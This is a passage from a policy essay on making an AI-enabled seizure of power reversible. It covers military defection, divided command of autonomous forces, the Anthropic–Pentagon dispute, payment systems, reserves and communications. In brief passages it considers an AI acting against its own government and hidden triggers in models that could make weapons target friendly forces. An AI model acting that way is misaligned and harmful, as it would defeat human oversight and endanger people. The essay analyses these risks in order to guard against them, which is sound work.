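In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Each had at least 1,000 participants. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within about a year of its peak. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected than when none did.

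The multiple of 46 almost certainly compares odds, not probabilities. If a campaign without defections had a 20% chance of success, or odds of one to four, multiplying the odds by 46 would raise the chance to 92%. The multiple also overstates the effect of defection itself, since soldiers tend to desert governments that are already losing. The period matters too, because Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s succeeded, so governments may have become better at keeping their forces loyal or at surviving protest. Still, the association is strong enough that anyone planning for a reversal should care a great deal about whether defection remains possible.

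Dividing the armed forces is an older precaution. Rulers who fear their army often set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias to balance it. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin examined the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years and found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had done this. Plotters can't be sure that the other forces won't intervene. However, creating a rival force angers the regular army and can provoke a coup. It also gives armed groups on both sides reasons to keep fighting, so an attempted coup can grow into a civil war.

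De Bruin's result is about protecting rulers, and the person most likely to take control in an AI-enabled power grab is a ruler. A president who creates a guard, chooses its officers and pays it from a private budget is harder for generals to overthrow, but also harder to arrest on a court's order, as investigators in Seoul found in January 2025. Dividing command makes a power grab easier to reverse only if the separate forces have different budgets and different authorities appoint their officers. Even then, the risk of civil war remains, and it should be weighed against every proposal to divide command.

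### What automation takes away

Militaries are already replacing some of the people who could refuse orders. Torges describes a "loyal wingman" arrangement in which one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, which replace human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives a broad objective, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and plans each manoeuvre and attack for the swarm. Higher levels of command could then be automated too, until one person directs a fully autonomous force.

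Anyone who gained control of the top of such a force could command a decisive share of the country's weapons. Torges considers three possibilities: a foreign enemy hacks the system, an insider uses it for a coup, or the AI itself acts against its government. The danger depends on how few commanders or systems control enough of the force to win, so it begins long before the last human leaves. If machines had guarded the airspace over Seoul and followed the president's instructions, the helicopters would have arrived 40 minutes earlier.

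Requiring a human to approve each attack may do little to preserve officers' power to refuse, because they can use that power only if they have enough time and information. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov had one alarm to think about, whereas someone who reviews a thousand recommended targets in a twelve-hour shift has 43 seconds for each, with no breaks, and will mostly approve them.

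Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from the control of nuclear weapons, where a few people also command overwhelming force.

*Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic codes prove who sent an order, and engineers harden the systems that carry it. These measures protect against hackers and impostors, but not against a president who gives illegal orders, because those orders are genuine.

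*Containment* limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and keeps all units from sharing the same weakness. Such a weakness might be a hidden trigger in a model that every unit runs. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that a hidden trigger could make weapons target friendly forces.

*Soundness of command* is a check on the order itself. Either several people must agree before the force moves, or those who receive an order can refuse it on narrow grounds, such as illegality. This is the closest match to what the two colonels did in Seoul.

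Commanders have good reasons to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control of the force. Soundness limits that control, and, as Torges points out, the commander usually has to agree to it. The result is visible in American nuclear practice, where launching a missile takes more than one officer but the president needs nobody's consent to give the order. A commander may resist soundness in good faith, out of worry that an enemy could exploit the check or that a second keyholder will freeze in a crisis. The best time to introduce soundness is probably before anyone knows who will benefit from its absence. A legislature can make it a condition of funding the first large autonomous force, and a leader near the end of a term may welcome limits on a successor.

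### How many commanders are enough

Suppose 30% of the force is enough to take power, and a controller has a 20% chance of winning over any one commander, independently of the others. The chance of winning over enough commanders to take power depends on how the country divides the force among them.

| Arrangement | Commanders the controller needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | 1 | 20% |
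| Three equal commands | 1 | 49% |
| Four equal commands | 2 | 18% |
| Ten equal commands | 3 | 32% |
| Twenty equal commands | 6 | 20% |
| A hundred equal commands | 30 | 1% |
| One force that moves only if three of five people approve | 3 | 6% |

Dividing command among a few generals can increase the risk. With three commands, the controller has three chances to find a willing general, each with a third of the force. Ten commands are still riskier than one, and twenty are about as risky as one. Division reliably reduces the risk only when the commands are small and numerous. Joint approval by five people brings the risk to 6%, because the controller needs a majority of them to move any of the force.

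These figures depend heavily on the assumed 20% chance of winning over each commander. If that chance is 40%, a controller facing a hundred commands succeeds over 98% of the time, since about 40 will go along and only 30 are needed. Joint approval then fails 32% of the time, like the payments that needed three of five signatures. Dividing a force into many pieces therefore protects it only if the chance that a typical commander gives in is lower than the share of the force a controller needs.

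When the controller is a lawful head of state, the hundred commanders' choices won't be independent, which is a serious problem. They all receive the same order and legal opinion on the same evening, and each watches what the others do, so far more than 20% may obey. A shared technical weakness has a similar effect. A 5% chance that one compromised model gives the controller every unit raises the risk from 1% to 6% with a hundred commands, and from 6% to 10.5% with joint approval.

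The table also leaves out the fighting. If a controller has a 20% chance of gaining each of a hundred commands, a failed attempt still leaves them with about twenty on average, facing eighty others. That may be better than a successful coup, but it could start the civil war that De Bruin warns about.

Joint approval can also keep the army from acting when the country really needs it. If each of the five people has a 20% chance of being dead, unreachable or unwilling at that moment, there is a 6% chance that fewer than three would approve. Requiring all five would cut the controller's chance to 0.03%, but the army would stay idle 67% of the times it was needed.

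### Ways to restrain an automated force

By this calculation, *small autonomous units under separate human officers* are the better choice if each unit is small enough. Each officer would hold the only keys to a unit with perhaps 1% of the country's autonomous firepower, and headquarters could send orders but could not take over the machines. A minister could get around this by replacing the officers, so they need fixed terms, or the legislature must consent to their appointment. The units must also fight together in a war, so they need a way to combine that no controller can use alone. One test is to give friendly hackers one senior officer's credentials and count how many units they can move.

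It is natural to require *joint approval* before pooling units or sending armed machines into a city. Who the approvers are matters more than how many there are. Five generals whom the president appointed last year would be little more of a check than one person. A defence minister, a chief of staff, the speaker of parliament, the leader of the opposition and a senior judge would be much harder to win over together. Nobody should be able to fill a vacancy alone during an emergency, because the controller could then arrest three approvers and appoint replacements. The units themselves should check for three valid keys, since a written rule alone won't stop a machine from acting.

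A *court veto* is weaker than it sounds, because courts are slow and judges hesitate to overrule a government in wartime. All eight justices agreed to remove Yoon, but their ruling came 111 days after lawmakers filed the impeachment motion, according to *Fate sealed*. A veto would work better if no armed machines were allowed in the capital until a judge agreed. Getting permission within 48 hours after deployment would be too late, because the lawmakers in Seoul had less than three hours to act.

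The simplest rule is a *ban on domestic use* of armed autonomous systems. Its great advantage is that breaches are obvious. Even a soldier or shopkeeper who knows nothing about emergency law knows that an armed robot outside parliament is illegal, and that shared knowledge helps people act together. The ban has to cover the police as well, or a controller will move the machines from one ministry to another. Engineers can add geographic locks that disable the weapons inside the country, but whoever writes the software updates can remove them. A country under invasion will need its weapons on its own soil, so someone has to be able to lift the ban, and the joint approvers are better candidates than the president.

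*Human-only domestic forces* would keep people in the police, the capital's garrison and the guard units at parliament and the central bank, where refusal to follow orders has mattered most. The controller would then depend on many individual decisions, as Kapp did in 1920. But human guards can do little against an army of machines that someone has allowed into the city, so this proposal also needs the ban.

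Buying from several suppliers guards against a secret loyalty in one company's systems, and the arithmetic is the same as for commanders. If each supplier independently has a 5% chance of a secret loyalty, relying on one supplier carries a 5% risk. Three equal suppliers raise the risk to 14%, because each provides a third of the force and 30% is enough. With four equal suppliers, a controller needs two compromised ones, and the risk falls to 1.4%. A government should therefore cap every supplier well below a decisive share and check that the suppliers haven't all built on the same underlying model.

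*Law-following AI* would restore refusal by building it into the machines. This needs no committee and works at machine speed, but it requires difficult legal judgments from the AI. A court can take months to settle whether a declaration of martial law is valid, while a machine would have to decide in seconds, perhaps on forged evidence. Narrow prohibitions are more realistic. A machine that would never keep lawmakers out of their chamber, seize a judge without a warrant or fire on unarmed people could have refused Yoon's orders while leaving the wider constitutional question to others. The weakness is common-cause failure, since one mistake or malicious update would affect every machine, while a hundred officers will reach somewhat different decisions. Law-following AI is therefore better as a supplement to human officers than as a replacement for them.

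If a legislature could adopt only two of these measures, it would probably get the most protection for the money from a domestic ban that three of five independent approvers can lift and from keeping human forces in the capital. Small units and law-following AI limit the damage if the ban fails.

### Speed, deterrence and cost

Committees are too slow to approve individual shots, because an incoming missile leaves seconds to respond. Torges also notes that once a rival automates, a military may be forced to do the same. Military planners will therefore object that these checks are too slow, but the objection is much weaker against requiring approval for where an armed force may go, since taking over a capital takes hours. Air defences can fire on missiles at machine speed without anyone having the power to send ground robots to the supreme court.

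Deterrence is harder to preserve under divided command, because an enemy who knows that three of five people must approve an operation could try to kill three of them or jam their communications. Units could have standing authority to resist a foreign attack at the border and need joint approval only for operations inside the country. But leaders could abuse this distinction, and a president who wants emergency powers has a reason to provoke a foreign crisis, as prosecutors said Yoon did. Containment, however, strengthens deterrence, because an enemy who hacks one unit gains control of only that unit.

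Staffing a domestic force with 20,000 people at $150,000 each would cost $3 billion a year, about 0.3% of a trillion-dollar defence budget like America's. A small country might find the same proportion of its population much harder to spare. Using several suppliers duplicates testing, maintenance and training, and small units that can't share everything will fight somewhat less well. A country that faces a likely invasion and has strong courts could reasonably accept more concentration than a safe country whose leader is already ignoring judges.

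### American rules

American law restrains soldiers more than machines, because the threat of a court martial cannot deter a drone. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal troops from enforcing the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it, but the Insurrection Act gives the president a broad exception. Military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and does not excuse them for carrying out a manifestly illegal one.

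The main document on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. Congress has mainly asked for information. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires it to report which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved.

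In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the military from using AI to kill without human authorisation, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. The department had just broken with one of its suppliers over terms that closely resemble the first two restrictions.

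### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company that sells AI to an army might be able to refuse its demands, as an officer can. The best test of this so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

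On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

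Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the people who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. In court, the company argued that the government was punishing it for its public views.

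The department argued that an army can't rely on a supplier that might limit or disable its tools during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic said it had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more broadly that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but that keeping control over lawful uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty the military shouldn't have to bear.

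Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. It also set aside the designation under a procurement law about sabotage by an "adversary". By then, no one disputed the evidence that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down models running on the department's systems. The judge also noted that the department had kept negotiating with the company after labelling it a threat.

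On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinions. The majority held that motive was irrelevant and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department would eventually need a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and subversion, and that an open contractual restriction was neither. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that it probably would agree to do so.

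The department did not wait for the outcome. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 13 October, the technology chief of Palantir, a large military software contractor, said that the department had finished replacing Claude and that operations had not been affected (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs some of the systems involved, so he has an interest in saying this, but nobody disputes that the department found other suppliers.

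Anthropic's refusal drew publicity and delayed the department by some months, but it didn't stop the department from getting AI on the terms it wanted. Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. A government needs only one capable supplier to agree. If each of four suppliers independently has a 50% chance of refusing a demand, the chance that all four refuse is about 6%. Punishing the first to refuse lowers that chance further, and Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being treated as a security threat. Even before the break, Anthropic's restrictions were only promises in a contract. The company had no way to detect violations, so it couldn't have resisted a secret one.

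Giving suppliers a remote switch would let them enforce their refusals, but it could also let the head of an AI company control the army. The department is right to worry about this, whatever one thinks of its conduct towards Anthropic. It would be better for the legislature to write a few prohibitions into law, require suppliers to train them into military models, and have independent testers confirm the result before delivery. The district court found that a deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself and can only be updated by replacing it with a new one. A prohibition trained into such a model would therefore last until the army installed a successor, unless someone tampered with the weights. In 2026, a willing department with other suppliers available took about seven months to install one.

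## Money, payments and reserves

The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because it could pay other suppliers. Even an automated army needs fuel, spare parts and chips, so whoever controls it has to keep buying them. People who refuse to work for the controller still have to pay their rent. Reversing a power grab therefore requires that others can deny the controller money and that the controller's opponents can still make and receive payments.

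These conditions conflict. Denying the controller money is easiest when several people must approve a payment and any of them can stop it, as the Reichsbank's cashier did in 1920. A dismissed nurse, however, is easiest to pay when nobody can stop the payment. Because the controller and the nurse mostly use the same banks, a country has to decide which payments need permission and who must give it.

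### Where a payment can stop

When a public hospital pays a nurse, someone can stop the money at each step. The government's payment office sends an instruction, and the central bank moves money from the government's account to the account of the nurse's bank. The bank adds it to her balance, and she spends it by card or withdraws it as cash.

| Layer | What it does | Who can stop a payment |
|---|---|---|
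| Central bank ledger | Records what the government and each bank hold, settles payments between banks | The governor, or the staff who run the ledger |
| Government payment office | Pays salaries, pensions and suppliers | The finance minister, or the officials with the credentials |
| Commercial banks | Hold the accounts of people and firms | The bank, or a government that gives it orders |
| Card networks | Connect the shopper's bank with the shop's bank | The network, the bank that issued the card, or the network's home government |
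| Foreign reserves | Pay for imports and support the currency | The foreign institution that holds them, or its government |
| Cash | Passes from hand to hand | Nobody at the moment of payment, though the state can cancel the notes |

A controller who holds the central bank can't run out of domestic money, because the bank can create more by adding to the government's account. Prices will eventually rise, but that could take months. The bank can't create dollars or gold, though, and foreign sellers of chips and aircraft parts will probably insist on one or the other. Outsiders can therefore deny a controller foreign money much more reliably than domestic money.

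Cash is the hardest form of payment to block, but it still depends on the state. In November 2016, India's government gave about four hours' notice before withdrawing legal tender status from notes that made up 86% of the currency by value. People had to take them to a bank. A controller could do the same to expose an opponent's cash savings, unless they were in another country's notes.

### Reserves in another country's vault

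Myanmar's generals seized power on 1 February 2021 and quickly took over the central bank. They installed a new governor and detained the reformist deputy governor, Bo Bo Nge, according to the South China Morning Post's *Myanmar coup*. On 4 February, an attempt was made in the central bank's name to move about $1 billion out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Reuters' *U.S. blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty $1 billion New York Fed* (2021) reports that the Fed's safeguards initially blocked the transfer and that American officials then stalled on approving it. President Biden soon signed an executive order on sanctions that deliberately named the central bank as part of the post-coup government. Sources in Radio Free Asia's *Denying Junta Access to Myanmar's Foreign Reserves Seen as Key Anti-Coup Goal* say the order let the New York Fed hold the money indefinitely.

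The generals controlled everyone in Myanmar who could have refused the $1 billion transfer, so the only remaining check was abroad. That check worked because a bank's routine safeguards held the money for a few days while politicians decided what to do. But the generals stayed in power without the money, and freezing it did not give it to their opponents.

Venezuela's gold shows how long such a freeze can last. In 2019, Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro. Each man appointed a board for Venezuela's central bank, and both claimed authority over its gold in the Bank of England's vaults. The UK Supreme Court ruled in December 2021 that English courts must follow the British government's recognition of Guaidó. In July 2022, the High Court in London ruled for Guaidó's board, refusing to give effect to Venezuelan rulings that had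 annulled his appointments to the board.

The opposition still didn't get the gold. Its interim government dissolved itself at the start of 2023, and American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. AFP's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026) reports that in October the new interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, demanded the gold back, more than six years after the freeze began. Martinez calculates in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (2026) that the 31 tonnes are now worth about $4 billion, twice their value at the time of the 2022 ruling.

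Foreign custody is much better at denying money to whoever seizes power than at supplying it to their opponents, because a custodian facing rival claims to an account is safest paying neither side. A country that wants its reserves to be usable after a coup should sign a contract with each custodian in advance, under the custodian's law, specifying who may draw on the reserves if the government loses the capital city.

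Both cases also depended on whom a foreign government chose to recognise. Foreign recognition is a weak safeguard against a lawful head of government who takes over step by step. If Myanmar's elected leader had replaced the governor and asked for the same $1 billion, the New York Fed might well have paid.

### Cutting off individuals

A controller can also use payments to punish people who refuse to cooperate. Canada provided a mild, brief example in February 2022, after truckers and other protesters against COVID-19 rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The government declared an emergency and ordered banks to stop dealing with anyone who took part in the blockades. The order needed no court approval and protected banks from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. Police sent names to the banks, which froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. Some were joint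 accounts, so spouses lost access too. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

A public inquiry concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold for an emergency. But in January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that it had not, and that the financial order had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

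When Canada froze the bank accounts of convoy protesters in 2022, the blockades were doing real harm and the country was not sliding into dictatorship. The case matters for reversibility because the banks could act within days, while the first court ruling took nearly two years. A handful of large banks hold most Canadian deposits, so one order could reach almost any depositor. In a power grab, freezing the accounts of a few hundred union organisers and senior officials could frighten thousands of others.

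Judges at the International Criminal Court in The Hague have been excluded for longer, and by a foreign government. In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions on the court's staff over its investigations of Americans and Israelis, and by the end of the year they covered eleven judges and prosecutors. In an interview with Le Monde that November, Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said that American companies had closed his accounts, including those with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. He could also no longer use ordinary bank cards, because nearly all of them run on American networks. The court's chief prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court as a whole.

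Guillou was living in Europe, where his work was legal, and he had euros. He could not use them normally because a card payment between two Europeans often depends on a company that must obey the US government. Cash is an alternative, but its share of payments by number fell from 68% in 2019 to 40% in 2024, according to figures from Piero Cipollone, a European Central Bank (ECB) board member, in Agence Europe's *Valdis Dombrovskis and Piero Cipollone try to reassure some MEPs*. Cipollone said non-European payment companies had gained from the decline.

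### What a digital currency would change

A central bank digital currency is digital money that the public can hold as a direct claim on the central bank. Its effect on a power grab depends almost entirely on its design. If every citizen had an account on one government ledger, a controller could freeze any account without asking a bank. The controller could also use the ledger to pay loyal soldiers, even if every commercial bank refused. A currency that people could pass between devices offline would work more like cash, and would leave a controller with less power than card payments do now.

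The ECB plans to offer both kinds in the digital euro. For online payments, it would keep a central database of balances, and each user's payment provider would see that user's transactions, according to *Digital Euro* (2026), a paper on the project's design. The central bank's transaction records would be pseudonymous at best. No single government runs the ECB, so this database is safer from a head of government than a national database would be. But the payment providers operate under national law, and a prime minister could order them to freeze accounts, much as Canada did.

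The offline digital euro stores value on a protected chip in a phone or card. When two people bring their phones together, the payer's balance falls, the recipient's rises and the payment is final. The recipient can spend the money before either phone reconnects. In the design described in the ECB's *Introduction to offline digital euro* (2026), money-laundering checks happen only when people load money onto a device or take it off. Only the payer and the recipient would know the details of payments in between.

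A controller could still stop people from loading money onto their phones, since that requires a payment provider and the central bank's systems. Money already on the phones would keep circulating, at least until the chips needed an update. GeekRadar's *The digital euro’s offline test comes down to the second payment* (2026) points out that a €100 bank balance is no help if the phone's offline balance is zero. People would therefore have to keep some money on their phones before a crisis, as they do with cash in their wallets.

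None of this is available yet. On 26 November 2026, euro-area leaders repeated their goal of agreeing the law by the end of the year. A year-long pilot is due to start in the second half of 2027, with 36 payment providers taking part and staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks as users, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). Its offline test covers payments between people but not yet in shops. The ECB might issue the digital euro in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026).

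The ECB has opposed a proposal for an offline-only digital euro. In Bloomberg Government's *ECB's Cipollone Argues Against a Purely Offline Digital Euro* (2025), Cipollone argues that people need the online version for internet shopping. An online version would be more convenient, and it would also have helped Guillou. But if the main worry is a controller at home, adding it creates most of the risk, while most of the protection comes from the offline version.

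In the United States, a housing law that took effect on 11 July 2026 bars the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency until the end of 2030. Duke University's *The CBDC Conspiracy Theory That Became Law* (2026), by Lee Reiners, explains that the ban borrows a definition that covers only currencies on a distributed ledger, the kind of shared record that cryptocurrencies use. The ban therefore doesn't seem to cover a digital dollar on an ordinary central database, the design that would give whoever controls it the most power. Fed chair Kevin Warsh says the Fed has no authority to issue a digital currency anyway, so the lack of authorization from Congress is a more important barrier than the ban. The ban also doesn't protect the accounts and cards that Americans already use, which a president could try to block through emergency powers.

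### Paying 50,000 people for six months

Suppose the five regions in the earlier example want to keep 50,000 essential staff at work after the controller stops their pay. These staff include nurses, power engineers, police officers and the people who run the regions' data centres. Paying them $4,000 a month each costs $200 million a month, so a reserve of $1.2 billion lasts six months. If the regions can still collect $80 million a month in local taxes, the reserve covers the remaining $120 million a month and lasts ten months.

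This assumes that the money can reach the staff. If the reserve is in a foreign bank and the staff have accounts at national banks, the controller can order those banks to reject the transfers. The holding time is then zero, no matter how large the reserve is.

Cash can replace the banks for a while, but it is heavy. Paying 50,000 staff for a month in $20 notes would take 10 million notes, which weigh about ten tonnes. Divided among 200 pay points, that is 50 kilograms of notes for every 250 staff. A region could distribute the notes in guarded vans, but it would have to store them beforehand, because the controller would be unlikely to deliver more.

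Splitting the reserve among countries makes it much less likely that the regions will lose all of it. Suppose each foreign custodian has an independent 30% chance of freezing the money. With a single custodian, the regions have a 30% chance of ending up with nothing. With $400 million in each of three countries, that chance falls to 3%, and they have a 78% chance of keeping at least four months' pay. The average is 4.2 months either way, but avoiding a total loss matters more to staff who can't go a month without wages.

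The custodians must also be independent of one another. If there is a 15% chance that all three follow the same order from Washington, the chance of losing everything rises from 3% to 17%. Three banks in three countries may have this weakness if they all hold dollars, since large dollar payments usually pass through American banks. Part of the reserve should be in another currency or in gold.

The reserve would cost less than its size suggests, because it can earn interest. If the regions borrow at 4% and hold safe bonds that pay 3.5%, the net cost is $6 million a year. The best way to test the payment route is to pay a few hundred volunteers from the reserve for a month without using the national treasury or any national bank. This would show whether the route works and which staff it doesn't reach.

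### Which safeguards are worth their cost

An *independent central bank* can refuse to create money for a controller and can keep settling payments for regional governments. Laws that stop a president from dismissing its governor are most useful during seizure, while officials are still deciding whom to obey. After that they may offer little protection, as Bo Bo Nge's arrest shows. Independence doesn't make crime or sanctions evasion easier, and it doesn't affect foreign leverage. But an unelected governor can also obstruct an elected government's legitimate plans, which is a reason to let the governor refuse only unlawful payments.

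Splitting authority over government payments probably gives the most protection for the effort. In Britain, the Treasury already needs approval from the Comptroller and Auditor General, an officer of the House of Commons, to draw on the government's main account. The prime minister can't dismiss the comptroller, whose removal requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. But the comptroller approves large totals and might not notice money for a private militia inside a defence budget. In a stronger system, pensions and hospital wages would continue automatically, but new payees and unusual transfers would also need a second institution's approval, given with its own key. If AI runs the payments, the software should not release the ones that need this approval without both keys. Such checks also catch fraud, but they can delay urgent spending and give a hostile legislature a way to paralyse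 the government.

Holding reserves in several jurisdictions raises the problem of foreign leverage most sharply, because each custodian's government gains some influence over the country's politics and may use it for its own ends. Dispersal can also help those who seize power. If Myanmar had spread its $1 billion among five countries, some of them friendly to the generals, the generals would probably have got part of it. A country should therefore choose custodians in countries with different interests and strong courts, and give each custodian the same written rule about who may withdraw money. Sanctions would remain possible because the custodians would still know whose money it was.

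*Cash* protects people whose banks have excluded them, and it works for people who can't use a smartphone. It also suits tax evaders and drug dealers, so many governments limit large cash payments. Those limits can stay without much harm to efforts to reverse a power grab, because people cut off from their banks need only enough for food and rent, far less than the millions a money launderer needs to move. It matters more that shops still accept cash and that towns still have cash machines. European lawmakers are negotiating rules on cash's legal tender status alongside the digital euro. A country under sanctions might smuggle foreign notes, but their weight and bulk make that hard on a large scale.

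Offline digital payments have the same strengths and risks, and a cap on each device can control the risks quite precisely. With a cap of $1,000, someone moving $1 million would need a thousand full devices. One device could hold the example's weekly pay of about $920, but not a month's pay. So a cap could allow weekly wages and still make serious crime inconvenient. Foreign leverage would depend on who makes the chips and controls their updates.

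*Cryptocurrency* can be held and sent without a bank or custodian, so it can cross a border that a controller has closed to ordinary transfers. Myanmar's shadow government, which opposes the generals, announced in December 2021 that it would accept Tether, a *stablecoin* (a privately issued token designed to keep the value of a dollar). But many stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins, as Reiners notes, so the issuer acts as a custodian. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but its price swings make it a poor way to hold six months of wages. Its ledger is also public, so a controller with strong AI might link payments to people. In Canada, police asked exchanges to stop dealing with 34 cryptocurrency addresses, which made the money harder to turn into dollars.

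Cryptocurrency also carries the greatest risk of crime and sanctions evasion. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, more than the whole reserve in the example, and the FBI blamed North Korea. A resistance might keep a small share of its reserve, perhaps one week's payroll, in cryptocurrency for people it can't reach any other way, and let several trustees hold the keys. Weakening anti-laundering rules for everyone would help criminals and hostile states far more than it would help a future reversal.

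### When the state no longer needs taxpayers

All these measures assume that a controller needs money from people who might withhold it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence. States have needed their citizens' work and taxes, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. If AI does most of the work, it will also generate most of the tax revenue. A government could then neglect or repress its people without becoming poorer.

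Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the ruler can use the income to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI income would give the same advantages to someone who had seized power deliberately, though Kulveit and colleagues mainly describe a gradual loss of human influence that nobody needs to plan.

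A tax strike has less force when citizens provide less of a government's revenue. Suppose citizens provide 80% of the revenue, and those who pay 30% of that share stop paying. The government loses 24% of its income, which is a crisis. If citizens provide only 10%, the same strike costs it 3%. The strikers would face just as much danger, but the government could ignore them.

Oil wealth doesn't always have this result. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on workers. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries, army and oil platforms. An AI-enabled state might not, and no government in history has been able to do without both its citizens' taxes and their work.

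*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the tokens AI systems process, also uses the comparison with rentier states. It overstates the case by placing Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, since the clearer harm there is political. It is more persuasive in advising governments to pass such taxes while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. But the tax could make a later power grab easier if all the revenue goes to the national treasury. A law could instead require the companies to send fixed shares directly to regional governments, the courts and households. Anyone who seized power would then have to change the law or coerce the companies to collect all the revenue.

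AI revenue would also leave fewer people able to put financial pressure on the state. If five companies pay most of the tax, their directors and foreign customers could cut the state's income more than millions of taxpayers could. The five companies might coordinate a refusal that no mass movement could, but a controller would need to threaten only five boards. If the controller already runs the main AI company, that check is gone too. Foreign suppliers of chips and other imports could still refuse the controller's money, as long as the controller can't make those goods at home.

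## Communications networks and trusted messages

Like the strikers of 1920, people who might defy a controller need some sign that others will join them, and the controller has a strong incentive to hide that sign.

Suppose 100 bank clerks would each refuse to process an illegal payment, but only if they expected at least 30 others to refuse too. If their union privately messages each clerk asking them to refuse, all 100 may still process the payment, because none of them knows who else got the message. If the union makes the same appeal on the evening news, every clerk knows that the others have probably heard it, and all 100 can refuse the next morning. Even secure private messages therefore can't fully replace a public channel.

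People reversing a power grab also have to send instructions, such as which hospitals should stay open during a strike, and receive reports. They have to prove their identity, because a call to disobey the government is of little use if anyone could have sent it.

### Algiers, April 1961

In the early hours of 22 April 1961, paratroopers under retired French generals seized Algiers. The generals, led by Maurice Challe, wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up French rule in Algeria. They arrested the government's representative, took over the local radio station and cut Algeria's links with the outside world.

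The Swiss consul general described the next few days in a dispatch printed in Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (2007). He couldn't telephone, telegraph or write to anyone abroad, and he learned from a station in mainland France that the city had changed hands. The blackout also hurt the plotters. A member of parliament who supported them gave the American consul general a long justification of the coup, but the consul general replied that he had no way to send it to Washington.

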